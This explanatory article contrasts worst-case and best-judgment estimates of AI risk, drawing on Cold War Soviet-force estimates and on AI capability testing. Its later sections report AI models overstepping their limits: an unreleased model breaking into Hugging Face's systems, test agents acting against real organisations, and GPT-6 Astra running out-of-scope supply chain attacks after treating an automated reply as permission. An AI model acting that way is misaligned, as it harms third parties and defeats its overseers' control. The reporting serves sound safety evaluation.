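# Worst-case and best-judgment estimates of AI capabilities and risks, and how to keep them independent of their authors' interests

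## What an estimate of AI capability or risk can say

Worst-case and best-judgment estimates are two ways of stating what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, or how much harm it may cause. A best-judgment estimate gives what its author thinks most likely, given all the evidence, with a range of uncertainty. A worst-case estimate is deliberately set at the severe end of what is possible or plausible. AI companies use both to decide whether to release a model and how closely to guard it, and governments use both to decide what to require of those companies. People who mistake a best judgment for a worst case will prepare for too little, and the reverse mistake may lead them to shelve a harmless product.

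Two roles come up constantly in this subject. The assessor is whoever produces the estimate, and the decision-maker is whoever acts on it.

### Capability and risk

Capability is what a model can do, and tests can measure at least part of it. An AI agent, for example, is a system that carries out a task of many steps by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, reported that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. This finding doesn't measure harm.

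Risk depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Safety-critical industries usually multiply the two, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of how established safety standards fit the most advanced AI. To get from capability to risk, an assessor needs facts that no test of the model can supply, such as who will have access to it, what those people want, and what they could have managed without it. For example, a model that can find flaws in software poses very different risks on the open internet and in a locked network with a dozen vetted users, even though its capability is the same in both.

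A statement of risk also needs a reference point. Inherent risk is the level before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place. Many AI developers prefer marginal risk, which is how much a model changes the risk relative to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers choose their baselines inconsistently. One compares its model with human performance, another with its own previous model, and another with a competitor's. If every developer compares its newest model with its last one, the total risk can keep rising while each reported increase stays small. A claim that a model adds little risk is therefore incomplete without its baseline.

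### One set of beliefs, several numbers

The figures in this table are invented. Suppose an assessor settles on five possible outcomes for the losses that one AI model might cause in its first year on the market.

| Loss in the first year (invented) | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| $1 million | 30% |
| $10 million | 20% |
| $100 million | 8% |
| $1 billion | 2% |

The mode is the most probable outcome, which here is no loss. The median is $1 million, the smallest amount that the actual loss has at least a 50% chance of not exceeding. The assessor calculates the mean by multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results. In millions of dollars, that is 0 + 0.3 + 2 + 8 + 20, or $30.3 million. The 95th percentile is $100 million, the smallest amount that the actual loss has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding.

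So an assessor with one set of beliefs can truthfully report $0, $1 million, $30 million or $100 million, and add that the worst outcome on the list is $1 billion. Two assessors who report different figures from this range may hold the same beliefs.

About two thirds of the mean comes from the last row, which has a probability of only 2%. If the assessor raises that row from $1 billion to $10 billion, the mean jumps to about $210 million, more than twice the 95th percentile, but the mode, the median and the 95th percentile do not change. Statisticians also call the mean the "expected" loss. The name is unfortunate because the mean matches no row in the table and can depend almost entirely on an event that will probably never happen.

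A best-judgment estimate is therefore a central estimate with its range, and its author should name the kind of centre. For the first version of the table, a fair estimate would be a median loss of $1 million, with a 10% chance of losing $100 million or more. Giving only the median would leave out the chance of a much larger loss, which most readers would want to know. Ziosi and colleagues similarly object that numerical risk scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Verbal labels can lose even more information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a full probability distribution as a statement of risk, but also a label such as "moderate", from which nobody could reconstruct even one row of the table.

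### Four senses of "worst case"

People who write about AI use "worst case" for at least four different things, and two of them are not outcomes at all.

One kind of estimate describes the worst imaginable outcome, with no probability attached. It does not set an upper limit on what could happen, because there may be worse outcomes that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a proposal to apply insurance methods to AI, sorts possible catastrophes into those that have already happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has yet imagined. The last group may be large for advanced AI. In drug regulation it is small, because doctors already know what harms to look for, such as liver damage, and the open question is how often a new drug causes them.

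Carpenter and colleagues propose that teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability of each and the losses it would cause. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A federal programme has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The exercise can calm people as well as alarm them, because underwriters can assign a very low probability to a specific but implausible scenario, which they can't do for a vague dread.

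A reasonable worst case is a severe scenario that the assessor judges plausible enough to plan for. British emergency planners use the term officially, and *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the UK government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country. In the government's scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill. The government gives this scenario a probability of between 5% and 25% over five years and rates its impact as catastrophic.

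Planners first write a scenario like the one in that entry, in which half the country falls ill, and only then assess how likely it is and what it would do. In a companion document on health threats, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), the government warns that such scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely. A worst case need not be remote, though, since 5–25% is the second-highest of the register's five likelihood bands. The definition contains no numerical cut-off for "highly unlikely", so the people who draw up a scenario decide what counts as plausible.

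A capability upper bound is the most that a model is shown or argued to be able to do under conditions chosen to bring out its full ability. It is a claim about the model, not directly about events in the world. Argument is needed because a model that fails a task may still succeed with better instructions or tools, or with more attempts. Testers call the effort to bring out everything a model can do elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release.

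They also report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. "Could not rule out" describes an upper bound on the risk. The companies had not found that the models helped novices, let alone that a novice was likely to build a weapon.

The last sense is a cautious assumption at each step of a calculation. In another invented case, a harm requires four things to go wrong in sequence, and the assessor believes each has a 20% chance of going wrong, given that the earlier ones have. The probability of the harm is then 0.16%. If the assessor enters 40% at every step "to be safe", the answer is 2.56%, sixteen times as high. Each input looks only mildly cautious, but the output matches no scenario that anybody has described. A reader who sees only the final figure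 cannot tell how much of it reflects evidence rather than caution.

### The assessor's question and the decision-maker's

Standard risk management separates risk analysis from risk evaluation. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk analysis as working out the likelihood and consequences of a harm, and risk evaluation as comparing the result with criteria fixed beforehand to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The assessor works out what is true and how sure we can be, and leaves the decision-maker to choose how much risk to accept.

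Older industries distinguish between estimating a risk and deciding how much risk is acceptable. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. An engineer can calculate the risk from a particular reactor, and may get it wrong, but can't calculate the limit, because it depends on how much risk a society will accept in exchange for electricity.

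An assessor who quietly decides how cautious to be, as well as estimating the risk, can cause the same worry to be counted twice. For example, an assessor who thinks the decision-maker is reckless may raise the estimate, and the decision-maker, unaware of this, may then add a safety margin. The European code of practice requires developers to include a safety margin when they apply their criteria for accepting risk. The margin must cover, among other things, weak elicitation and the chance that users get round the safeguards. That seems the right place for a margin, because everyone can see how large it is and argue about it.

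The separation is never complete, because somebody must choose which harms to examine, and that choice reflects values as well as facts. The standards deal with this by placing the choice in a planning stage, before the analysis begins.

AI risk assessments vary in how far they separate estimating risk from deciding what to do about it. Bengio and colleagues summarise evidence and make no specific policy recommendations. Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers to be independent of the underwriters who set probabilities, and the decision-makers to be separate from both. Inside a company, the roles are much less separate. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Judging whether safeguards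 are sufficient involves judging how much risk to accept, so the group that advises on the facts is already making part of the decision.

### Two ways to be wrong, and who pays

An assessor can miss a danger that exists or raise an alarm about one that does not. Different people pay for the two mistakes.

During a test in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running on the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The underestimate harmed Hugging Face first and OpenAI later, when it paused one kind of training for about two weeks and introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing needed.

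A false alarm directly costs the developer money, through delayed sales and safeguards it did not need. It also harms customers, such as a biologist whose legitimate questions the model refuses to answer. False alarms are harder to document than missed dangers, because a missed danger may end in an incident with a known date and victim, while an unnecessary safeguard usually stays in place and nobody learns that it was unnecessary. The extra protections of 2025 may have prevented a disaster or nothing at all, and the tests that prompted them could not show which.

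Governments risk the same two errors on a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society unprotected.

### Who assesses AI, and what a capability threshold does

Four groups now assess AI capabilities and risks. Developers' own staff test their models, usually under a published safety framework; Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Outside evaluators test models or review safety claims, though they often depend on the developer for access. Governments have set up their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Forecasters estimate the probability of future developments, and Bengio and colleagues drew on the Forecasting Research Institute's work for their scenarios. The first three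 groups mostly produce evidence about capability, while forecasters are more likely to give an explicit best judgment about what will happen.

Developers' frameworks usually link estimates to actions through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, the company may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At "Critical", safeguards must be in place while the model is still in development. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it has kept the general idea. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, published by People Matters, describes a later proposal that all developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards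 before they pass each of a series of shared thresholds.

Regulators have tended to use a cruder trigger, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The Act uses computation as a proxy for capability, much as the companies' frameworks use capability as a proxy for risk.

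Most thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set one at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which examined Anthropic's policy before the company rewrote it in February 2026, found a fairly precise quantity in only one of the policy's thresholds.

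Wording like this leaves open which kind of estimate should trigger action. Test results can suggest that a model probably doesn't give significant help without ruling out that it does. A reader who relies on best judgment would then release the model, while one who relies on the worst case would hold it back. OpenAI has acted on both kinds of finding. In August 2026 it paused work on a model named Astra because Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that it believed Astra had reached that level.

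## Deciding which estimate is wanted: the lesson of Cold War intelligence

Before an assessor starts work, somebody has to decide whether to estimate the most likely outcome or the worst plausible one. American intelligence agencies estimated Soviet military power for more than forty years without anyone settling this. Many of the true figures are now known, so we can check the agencies' forecasts against them.

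Raymond Garthoff evaluated much of the American intelligence record in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of *Watching the Bear*, the Central Intelligence Agency's collection of essays on its own Soviet analysis, edited by Haines and Leggett. According to Garthoff, nobody directly asked whether American policy should prepare for the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. That choice belonged to policymakers, but analysts sometimes made it for them by leaning toward the most plausible worst case. They thought this was prudent because an underestimate could lead to losing a war, while an overestimate would only lead to unnecessary defense spending.

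Garthoff had worked on some of these estimates himself. He spent seven years at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that then worked only for the Air Force, and joined the CIA's Office of National Estimates in late 1957. In an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998), he said that until September 1961 he was mainly responsible for drafting estimates of Soviet foreign policy and general strategy. In those years the Air Force formally dissented from several judgments of Soviet intentions in the annual estimates, so his account of that dispute is a participant's.

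National Intelligence Estimates were forecasts that all the agencies tried to agree on. In the 1950s the CIA drafted them, mostly from material the armed services supplied on weapons, and an agency that disagreed could add a footnote.

### How two questions became one

From 1946 to 1952, analysts wrote one series of estimates on whether Soviet leaders intended to start a war and another on what Soviet forces could do if they did. They based the capability series on worst cases, usually set eighteen months to two years ahead, and did not address how likely war was. As each date approached, they postponed the danger by the same interval. In August 1950 the CIA credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs available for use against the United States, although the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons.

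By 1956, U.S. intelligence agencies were mixing worst-case and best-judgment estimates. That March they estimated the Soviet forces that could attack the United States through mid-1959, in a document reprinted in the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. They defined their subject, "gross capabilities", as the "probable maximum" scale of attack. But they also described the forces as ones the Soviet Union "could acquire, and which we believe it is likely to acquire by 1959", and warned in the same sentence that they could not say with confidence that it would have them.

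The drafters gave one set of figures for both what a country could acquire, which is an upper limit, and what it was likely to acquire, which is a best judgment. A planner reading the figures could not work out either one. People inside the CIA noticed the problem. An early issue of its journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, carried two articles on what analysts meant by "capabilities" and what they should mean by it if their usage was inconsistent.

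### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Garthoff's figures contain large errors in both directions. An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile, which can reach the United States from Soviet territory.

| Forecast, and when the agencies made it | Number forecast | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers (1955–57) | 700–800 | Never more than 150, plus about 50 tankers |
| ICBMs by mid-1961 (December 1957) | Up to 500 | 4 |
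| ICBMs by mid-1966, Air Force view (June 1961) | Up to 1,450 | 209 in 1963–65; nearly 700 by mid-1967 |
| Medium bombers by 1958 (1954–57) | About 700 | More than twice as many by 1960 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers by mid-1961 and after (1960) | 250 | 709 at the peak |
| ICBMs by mid-1970 (October 1964) | 400–700 | 1,371 |

The bomber gap began at the Aviation Day display of 1955, where the Soviet Air Force flew what seem to have been the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. By their usual rule for how much of its fleet a force can get into the air, that meant up to 40 were in service. According to the CIA's history, the ten were apparently all the Bisons built by then.

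Analysts had little other evidence, so they reasoned from what they thought the Soviet Union would need. Since the United States was building a large intercontinental bomber force, they expected Moscow to want one too. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986*, Stoertz, who joined the estimates staff in 1956, recalled that the expected bombers were not appearing in Soviet air force units or coming out of the factories. CIA analysts studied the aircraft plants, partly from U-2 spy plane photographs, and by 1958 they had lowered their estimates.

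By then the United States feared a missile gap. Between 1954 and early 1957 the agencies had forecast that the first Soviet ICBMs would be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In what Garthoff calls a somewhat panicked reaction, the estimators changed the date to 1958 or 1959 and forecast a rapid build-up. As late as August 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have up to 700 ICBMs by mid-1963.

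Most of these missile figures are the tops of ranges. "Up to 500" gives a ceiling, so it isn't strictly false when the true number turns out to be four, but a hurried reader will take it for a forecast. Politicians had little reason to be careful about the difference. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes John F. Kennedy as saying he wished to avoid the conflicting claims about dates and numbers because these "largely involve difference of degree", although the claims differed by hundreds of missiles.

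Estimators also had to decide what to count. In late 1959, according to an internal history by the CIA (1975), they first prioritised the number of launchers over the total number of missiles, because launchers mattered more militarily. The same estimates started the agencies' long dispute with the Air Force over how large the Soviet programme would be.

In a 1968 paper, part of its *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA accepted that its estimates "contributed to" the crisis but denied that they caused it. In an earlier paper in the same file, the agency admitted that it did not know precisely how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had, an admission that would have been more useful to the public than any of the forecasts.

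### How much the budgets explain

The agencies disagreed about the number of missiles, and the order of their estimates is suggestive. Air Force intelligence gave the highest numbers, and the intelligence staffs of the State Department and the Joint Chiefs gave numbers nearly as high. The CIA took what Garthoff calls a high middle position. Army and Navy intelligence gave far lower estimates, which were closer to the truth.

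The Air Force operated America's heavy bombers and land-based ICBMs, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for money. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same defence budget. Garthoff says the services' intelligence chiefs took a keen interest in the estimates because defence planners used them and the results affected each service's programmes.

The agencies' estimates mostly matched their budget interests, but not entirely. The State Department bought no missiles, yet its analysts' estimates were nearly as high as the Air Force's. The Army and Navy had reason to welcome a small Soviet missile force, so their better forecasts do not show that they were less influenced by self-interest. When an estimate suits its author, that is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, and here the evidence was thin enough to support almost any number.

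During the long pause in Soviet ICBM tests in 1958 and 1959, for example, analysts at the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the Soviet engineers had run into problems. The Air Force concluded that they had none and were already deploying the missile. Nobody could settle the matter until 1961, when evidence, mainly satellite photographs, showed that Moscow had deployed only a few of its bulky first ICBMs and was waiting for a better design. The agencies cut their estimate sharply that September.

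Missing information therefore explains how the estimates could be so far apart and so wrong, but not why the Air Force's were always the highest. Its budget probably explains part of this, along with the general habit of treating the higher number as the safer one.

Better questions could sometimes correct an estimate, as satellite evidence did. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced a large cut in his armed forces, which he said numbered 3,624,000. The American estimate was 4,325,000. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, ordered a review. Each American service recounted its Soviet counterpart, and the combined total rose. CIA staff then asked the services to justify their claims in detail, and in many cases they could not. By May all the agencies had agreed that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct".

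### The weapons that analysts undercounted

The same agencies that overestimated the Soviet ICBM force by hundreds of missiles also missed hundreds of weapons aimed at Europe and Asia. They forecast that the Soviet medium bomber force would level off at about 700 aircraft, but it grew to more than twice that size. In 1960 they estimated that the Soviets would need 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles. As they found new sites under construction, they raised the expected ceiling to 300, then 450, then 650, and got it about right only in March 1963, when some 600 launchers were already complete.

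Garthoff attributes this less to missing information than to mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an opponent sees the world as you do. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean, while Soviet planners gave high priority to weapons that could hit the American and allied nuclear forces stationed close to Soviet borders. In 1963 the estimators admitted "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for a build-up that would have been easy to understand from the Soviet point of view.

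Hedging toward the worst case had not prevented this mistake, because analysts had hedged on the threat they already worried about and made no comparable allowance for others. A European government that relied on the American figures would have had a worst-case estimate of the threat to the United States but an underestimate of the threat to itself.

In the mid-1960s the agencies went wrong about Soviet ICBMs as well, this time by forecasting too few. In 1964 they stated, with no dissent, that they did not believe Moscow would try to match the total number of American long-range missiles and bombers, and they repeated this judgment for the next four years. They reasoned that a few hundred well-protected missiles would be enough to deter an attack, which was true. But the United States also said it wanted deterrence, and it had chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. Garthoff finds it hard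 to understand why the estimators didn't expect the Soviet Union to want as many.

Even the Air Force, which dissented in 1964 in favour of a higher figure, forecast only 600 to 900 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1970, when the Soviet Union had 1,371. The Air Force still had the budget interest it had in 1961, so money alone cannot explain these errors. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* concludes that the agencies underestimated ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as many as they had overestimated them in the 1950s. The later error was a much smaller share of the total because the Soviet force had grown so much.

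In a 1974 article in *Foreign Policy*, the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress during the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. He found that most of the forecasts had been too low, which contradicted critics of the arms race who held that the United States habitually exaggerated Soviet plans and then armed itself against the exaggeration. He was right about those years, but his evidence began after the missile gap and cannot show that the earlier estimates were sound or that later ones would be too low.

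Some estimators responded to the run of errors by widening their range. In 1970 they offered three possible futures, with from 1,350 to 2,100 ICBM launchers. The range honestly reflected what they knew and included the eventual number, 1,601, but Garthoff considers it too broad to have been of much use.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s, critics could point to several years of official underestimates and to a Soviet missile force that was still improving. Members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought the estimates of 1974 and 1975 were too complacent about Soviet weapons and aims. They proposed giving a panel of outsiders the same secret data and asking it for an alternative estimate. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, refused. His successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The panel, known as "Team B" and led by the historian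 Richard Pipes, worked alongside the official estimators that summer and autumn.

The sponsors had a serious argument. According to a critique of the estimates reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), official analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders shared a Western idea of deterrence and had ignored the political pressure those leaders might exert with nuclear superiority. Mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as you do, had misled the agencies before, and a second team with different assumptions is a reasonable way to look for it.

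But the sponsors wanted a panel that already took a more sceptical view of Moscow, and several of them were campaigning against the arms-control talks with the Soviet Union. Nobody asked Team B for an estimate labelled as the worst case the evidence would allow. Team B presented its severe reading of the evidence as a correction to the official view of what was likely, and its main conclusions soon reached the press.

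Team B's record was poor. It forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It predicted a mobile system for shooting down missiles, which the Soviet Union never fielded. It described a relentless build-up shortly after Soviet leaders had slowed the growth of military spending. American intelligence had no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a way to track submarines without sound, and Team B treated the lack of evidence as ominous. A panel that reasons like this will be alarmed whether or not it finds evidence of a weapon.

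Garthoff is not a neutral judge of the episode. The Wilson Center's *Amb. Raymond L. Garthoff* introduces him as well known for refuting Team B's account of Soviet nuclear doctrine. But the comparison of 500 bombers with 235 doesn't depend on his judgment, and his chapter also reports errors by the official side. In every year from 1978 to 1985, even the low end of the agencies' forecasts for Soviet nuclear warheads was above the number the Soviet Union deployed. He says that Team B had little to do with these errors, and that when the agencies did raise their figures for missile accuracy, they were responding to Soviet tests.

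Steven Rosen, a Harvard professor who commented on the chapter, defended the exercise. He agreed that Team B got some forecasts wrong, but thought it had made analysts face the possibility that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons differently from Americans. Richard Betts of Columbia University thought an exercise like this should expose each side's unstated biases and make them compete, and he was troubled that the organisers ended it without a full confrontation between the teams.

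Betts seems right about this. Two teams that start from opposite assumptions will probably produce different numbers, and a decision-maker learns little from the gap unless each team has to say which assumption accounts for it. Garthoff remarked that a more imaginative "Team C" had been needed in 1976. The estimates covered the next ten years, and by the end of that period Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for disarmament, which neither team had prepared anyone for.

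### Estimates that change the thing they measure

All these comparisons assume that the Soviet force would have been the same size whatever Americans thought about it. Garthoff criticizes analysts for nearly always making this assumption. Soviet leaders were also watching the United States. If Washington reacted to a high estimate by building more weapons, Moscow might build more in response. The next American estimate would then show a larger threat, and the original overestimate would seem to have been an accurate forecast.

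There are signs of such a reaction. From 1963 to 1967 the United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers. In the next five years the Soviet Union added 1,050, a build-up that Team B and others called unprecedented. Soviet intelligence also appears to have exaggerated Western plans for war, and in 1981 it began an alert against a surprise nuclear attack that lasted through much of the decade.

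It is much less certain how much of this began with American estimates. Garthoff concedes that their influence on policy is hard to judge, and that the United States generally did not design its forces to match or counter Soviet ones. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, doubted that military intelligence had much overall effect on policy. Wohlstetter's figures also fit the theory poorly, since American officials forecast too few Soviet missiles for much of the 1960s.

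Still, a forecast about an opponent who reacts is incomplete unless it specifies what the opponent will be reacting to. A few estimators tried to allow for this, but that meant guessing at the reaction, and the guess could be wrong. In 1956 the drafters noted that Soviet demand for bombers would depend partly on how good the defences against them became. Ten years later, their successors assumed that Moscow would limit its missile force to avoid provoking a larger American one, and their forecast was far too low.

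The problem also arises for AI, often in the opposite direction. If a high estimate of risk leads a developer to add safeguards and no harm follows, the estimate will look exaggerated even if it was right.

### What to put in the commission

Whoever commissions an assessment should write down, before the work starts, which question the assessment should answer and who chose it. They should usually ask for both a best judgment and a reasonable worst case, stated separately. The worst case should come with its assumptions and a rough probability. In December 1957, that would have meant one number for the missiles analysts expected the Soviet Union to have by mid-1961, and another for the most its factories might produce if everything went well.

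A developer that wants to know whether a new model would significantly help novices make a biological weapon should ask the assessor how likely they think this is and, separately, whether the tests are good enough to rule it out. Nobody higher up in the company should then be able to pass on the second answer as though it were the first.

The commission's wording should also guard against mistakes that can occur whether the estimate is of the likely case or the worst. If the assessor is to look for the worst case, the commission should name every harm this covers, or the assessor will apply the caution to whichever harm is already in the news. The commission should also state which safeguards and which responses by other people the assessor should assume. Betts thought the most useful thing the national estimates could do was make readers notice the differences between what analysts had observed,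 deduced and assumed. A commissioner can require the assessor to present these separately. The commissioner can also ask for the working behind any number, as the CIA did with the services in 1960.

The decision-maker then chooses which of the two estimates to act on. An assessor who has a view on whether it is wise to plan for the worst should put it in a covering note and not adjust the figures to fit it. If the commission doesn't specify which estimate to produce, the assessor should ask before starting and write the answer on the first page of the report.

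## Estimating the most a model can do

A worst-case estimate of a model's ability is hard to produce from tests alone, because weak elicitation can hide what the model can do.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish the least a model can do but never the most. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in a benchmark. When another team gave the same model better software to work with, it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

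To claim an upper bound on a model's capabilities, testers therefore get the best performance they can from it, then give reasons to believe that no relevant actor could get much better.

### How testers build an upper bound

The assessor first defines the threat by specifying an attacker's skills, budget and aim. According to Barnett and Thiergart, testers who study misuse don't have to find every ability a model has, as long as they are better than the attackers at finding the dangerous ones. Testers can realistically outdo amateurs, but it is doubtful that they can outdo governments. Testing is harder still if the concern is that the model itself might act against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no person has found.

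Testers then remove whatever would hide ability. Companies train public models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block such requests. Refusal training and classifiers both lower test scores without making the underlying model less able. Outside testers can remove them only if the developer cooperates.

The model also needs good tools, enough attempts, and enough computing power. Suppose it solves a problem in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in sixty tries is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. But a model often fails the same way each time, so testers should run the extra attempts rather than rely on the calculation. They should also ask whether an attacker could make sixty tries and would know which one had worked. The UK's AI Security Institute found that raising limits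 on computing changes how capable AI agents appear and even how fast the field seems to be advancing.

The next step is to compare the model's score with people's scores. A score of 40% could be alarming or trivial, depending on what a trained biologist scores on the same questions. Expert scores help show whether a model could stand in for an expert, but not how much it would help a novice, because that depends on what the novice could have done without it.

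No team can try every way of using a model, so the assessor adds a margin to the estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends building margins into thresholds because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. It is harder to decide how large the margin should be. One sensible way is to measure how much earlier models' scores rose in the year after release, as people found better ways to use them, and check whether a similar rise would take the new model over the threshold. The report should list the margin on its own line so that nobody counts it twice.

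Last, the testers list what they did not try, such as larger budgets, better tools or a skilled person guiding the model.

Testing a model generously, with more tools and fewer safeguards, can be dangerous. In one AISI cyber exercise in 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, CyberScoop reported. AISI ran a later test without internet access, which was safer but removed a tool that a real attacker would have. Internet access therefore belongs on that test's list of things not tried.

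### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI published a study of gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models, that followed most of these steps. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can retrain the model or run it without the company's monitoring. OpenAI could not recall the models if it had misjudged them.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how much harm a determined attacker could do with the larger model. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they made a version that no longer refused requests and trained it further in biology and cybersecurity.

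Refusals had hidden a good deal of the model's ability. On one set of questions about biological threats, the public model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the expert baseline. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
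|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, which users could reach only through the company | Worse on all but one of OpenAI's tests; about equal on outside tests | Worse on every test |
| Open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen) | Usually level or slightly ahead | No comparison |
| Human experts | Ahead on some tests, behind on others | No measured baseline |

In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved any of the simulated networks without hints, and most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but on a live system they would probably alert the defenders.

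Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models but did not significantly advance them. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The argument depends largely on the comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so if gpt-oss was no better than o3 even after retraining, it should be below High too. This is reasonable, but any mistake in judging o3 would also affect the judgment of gpt-oss.

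The researchers acknowledge that their comparison with other open-weight models is biased. They did not retrain those models, so they underestimated the worst those models could do. As a result, the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to public capabilities, which is a safer error than understating it.

They also acknowledged that they might not have reached the model's full ability. Their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. Attackers can also keep the weights for years and apply methods that nobody had in August 2025, so an upper bound for an open-weight model needs a larger margin than one for a model its developer can withdraw.

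### What a test without safeguards shows about ordinary use

In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, had attacked targets outside the scope of a simulated security test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour.

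The result shows that Astra could carry out the whole attack in the simulation and sometimes did. The 29.2% rate does not predict how often ordinary sessions would end in an attack, because few users give a model a hacking task and the public version has safeguards that AISI removed.

The instructions also affected the result. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still attacked simulated internet targets, but only occasionally.

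OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's coding work, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

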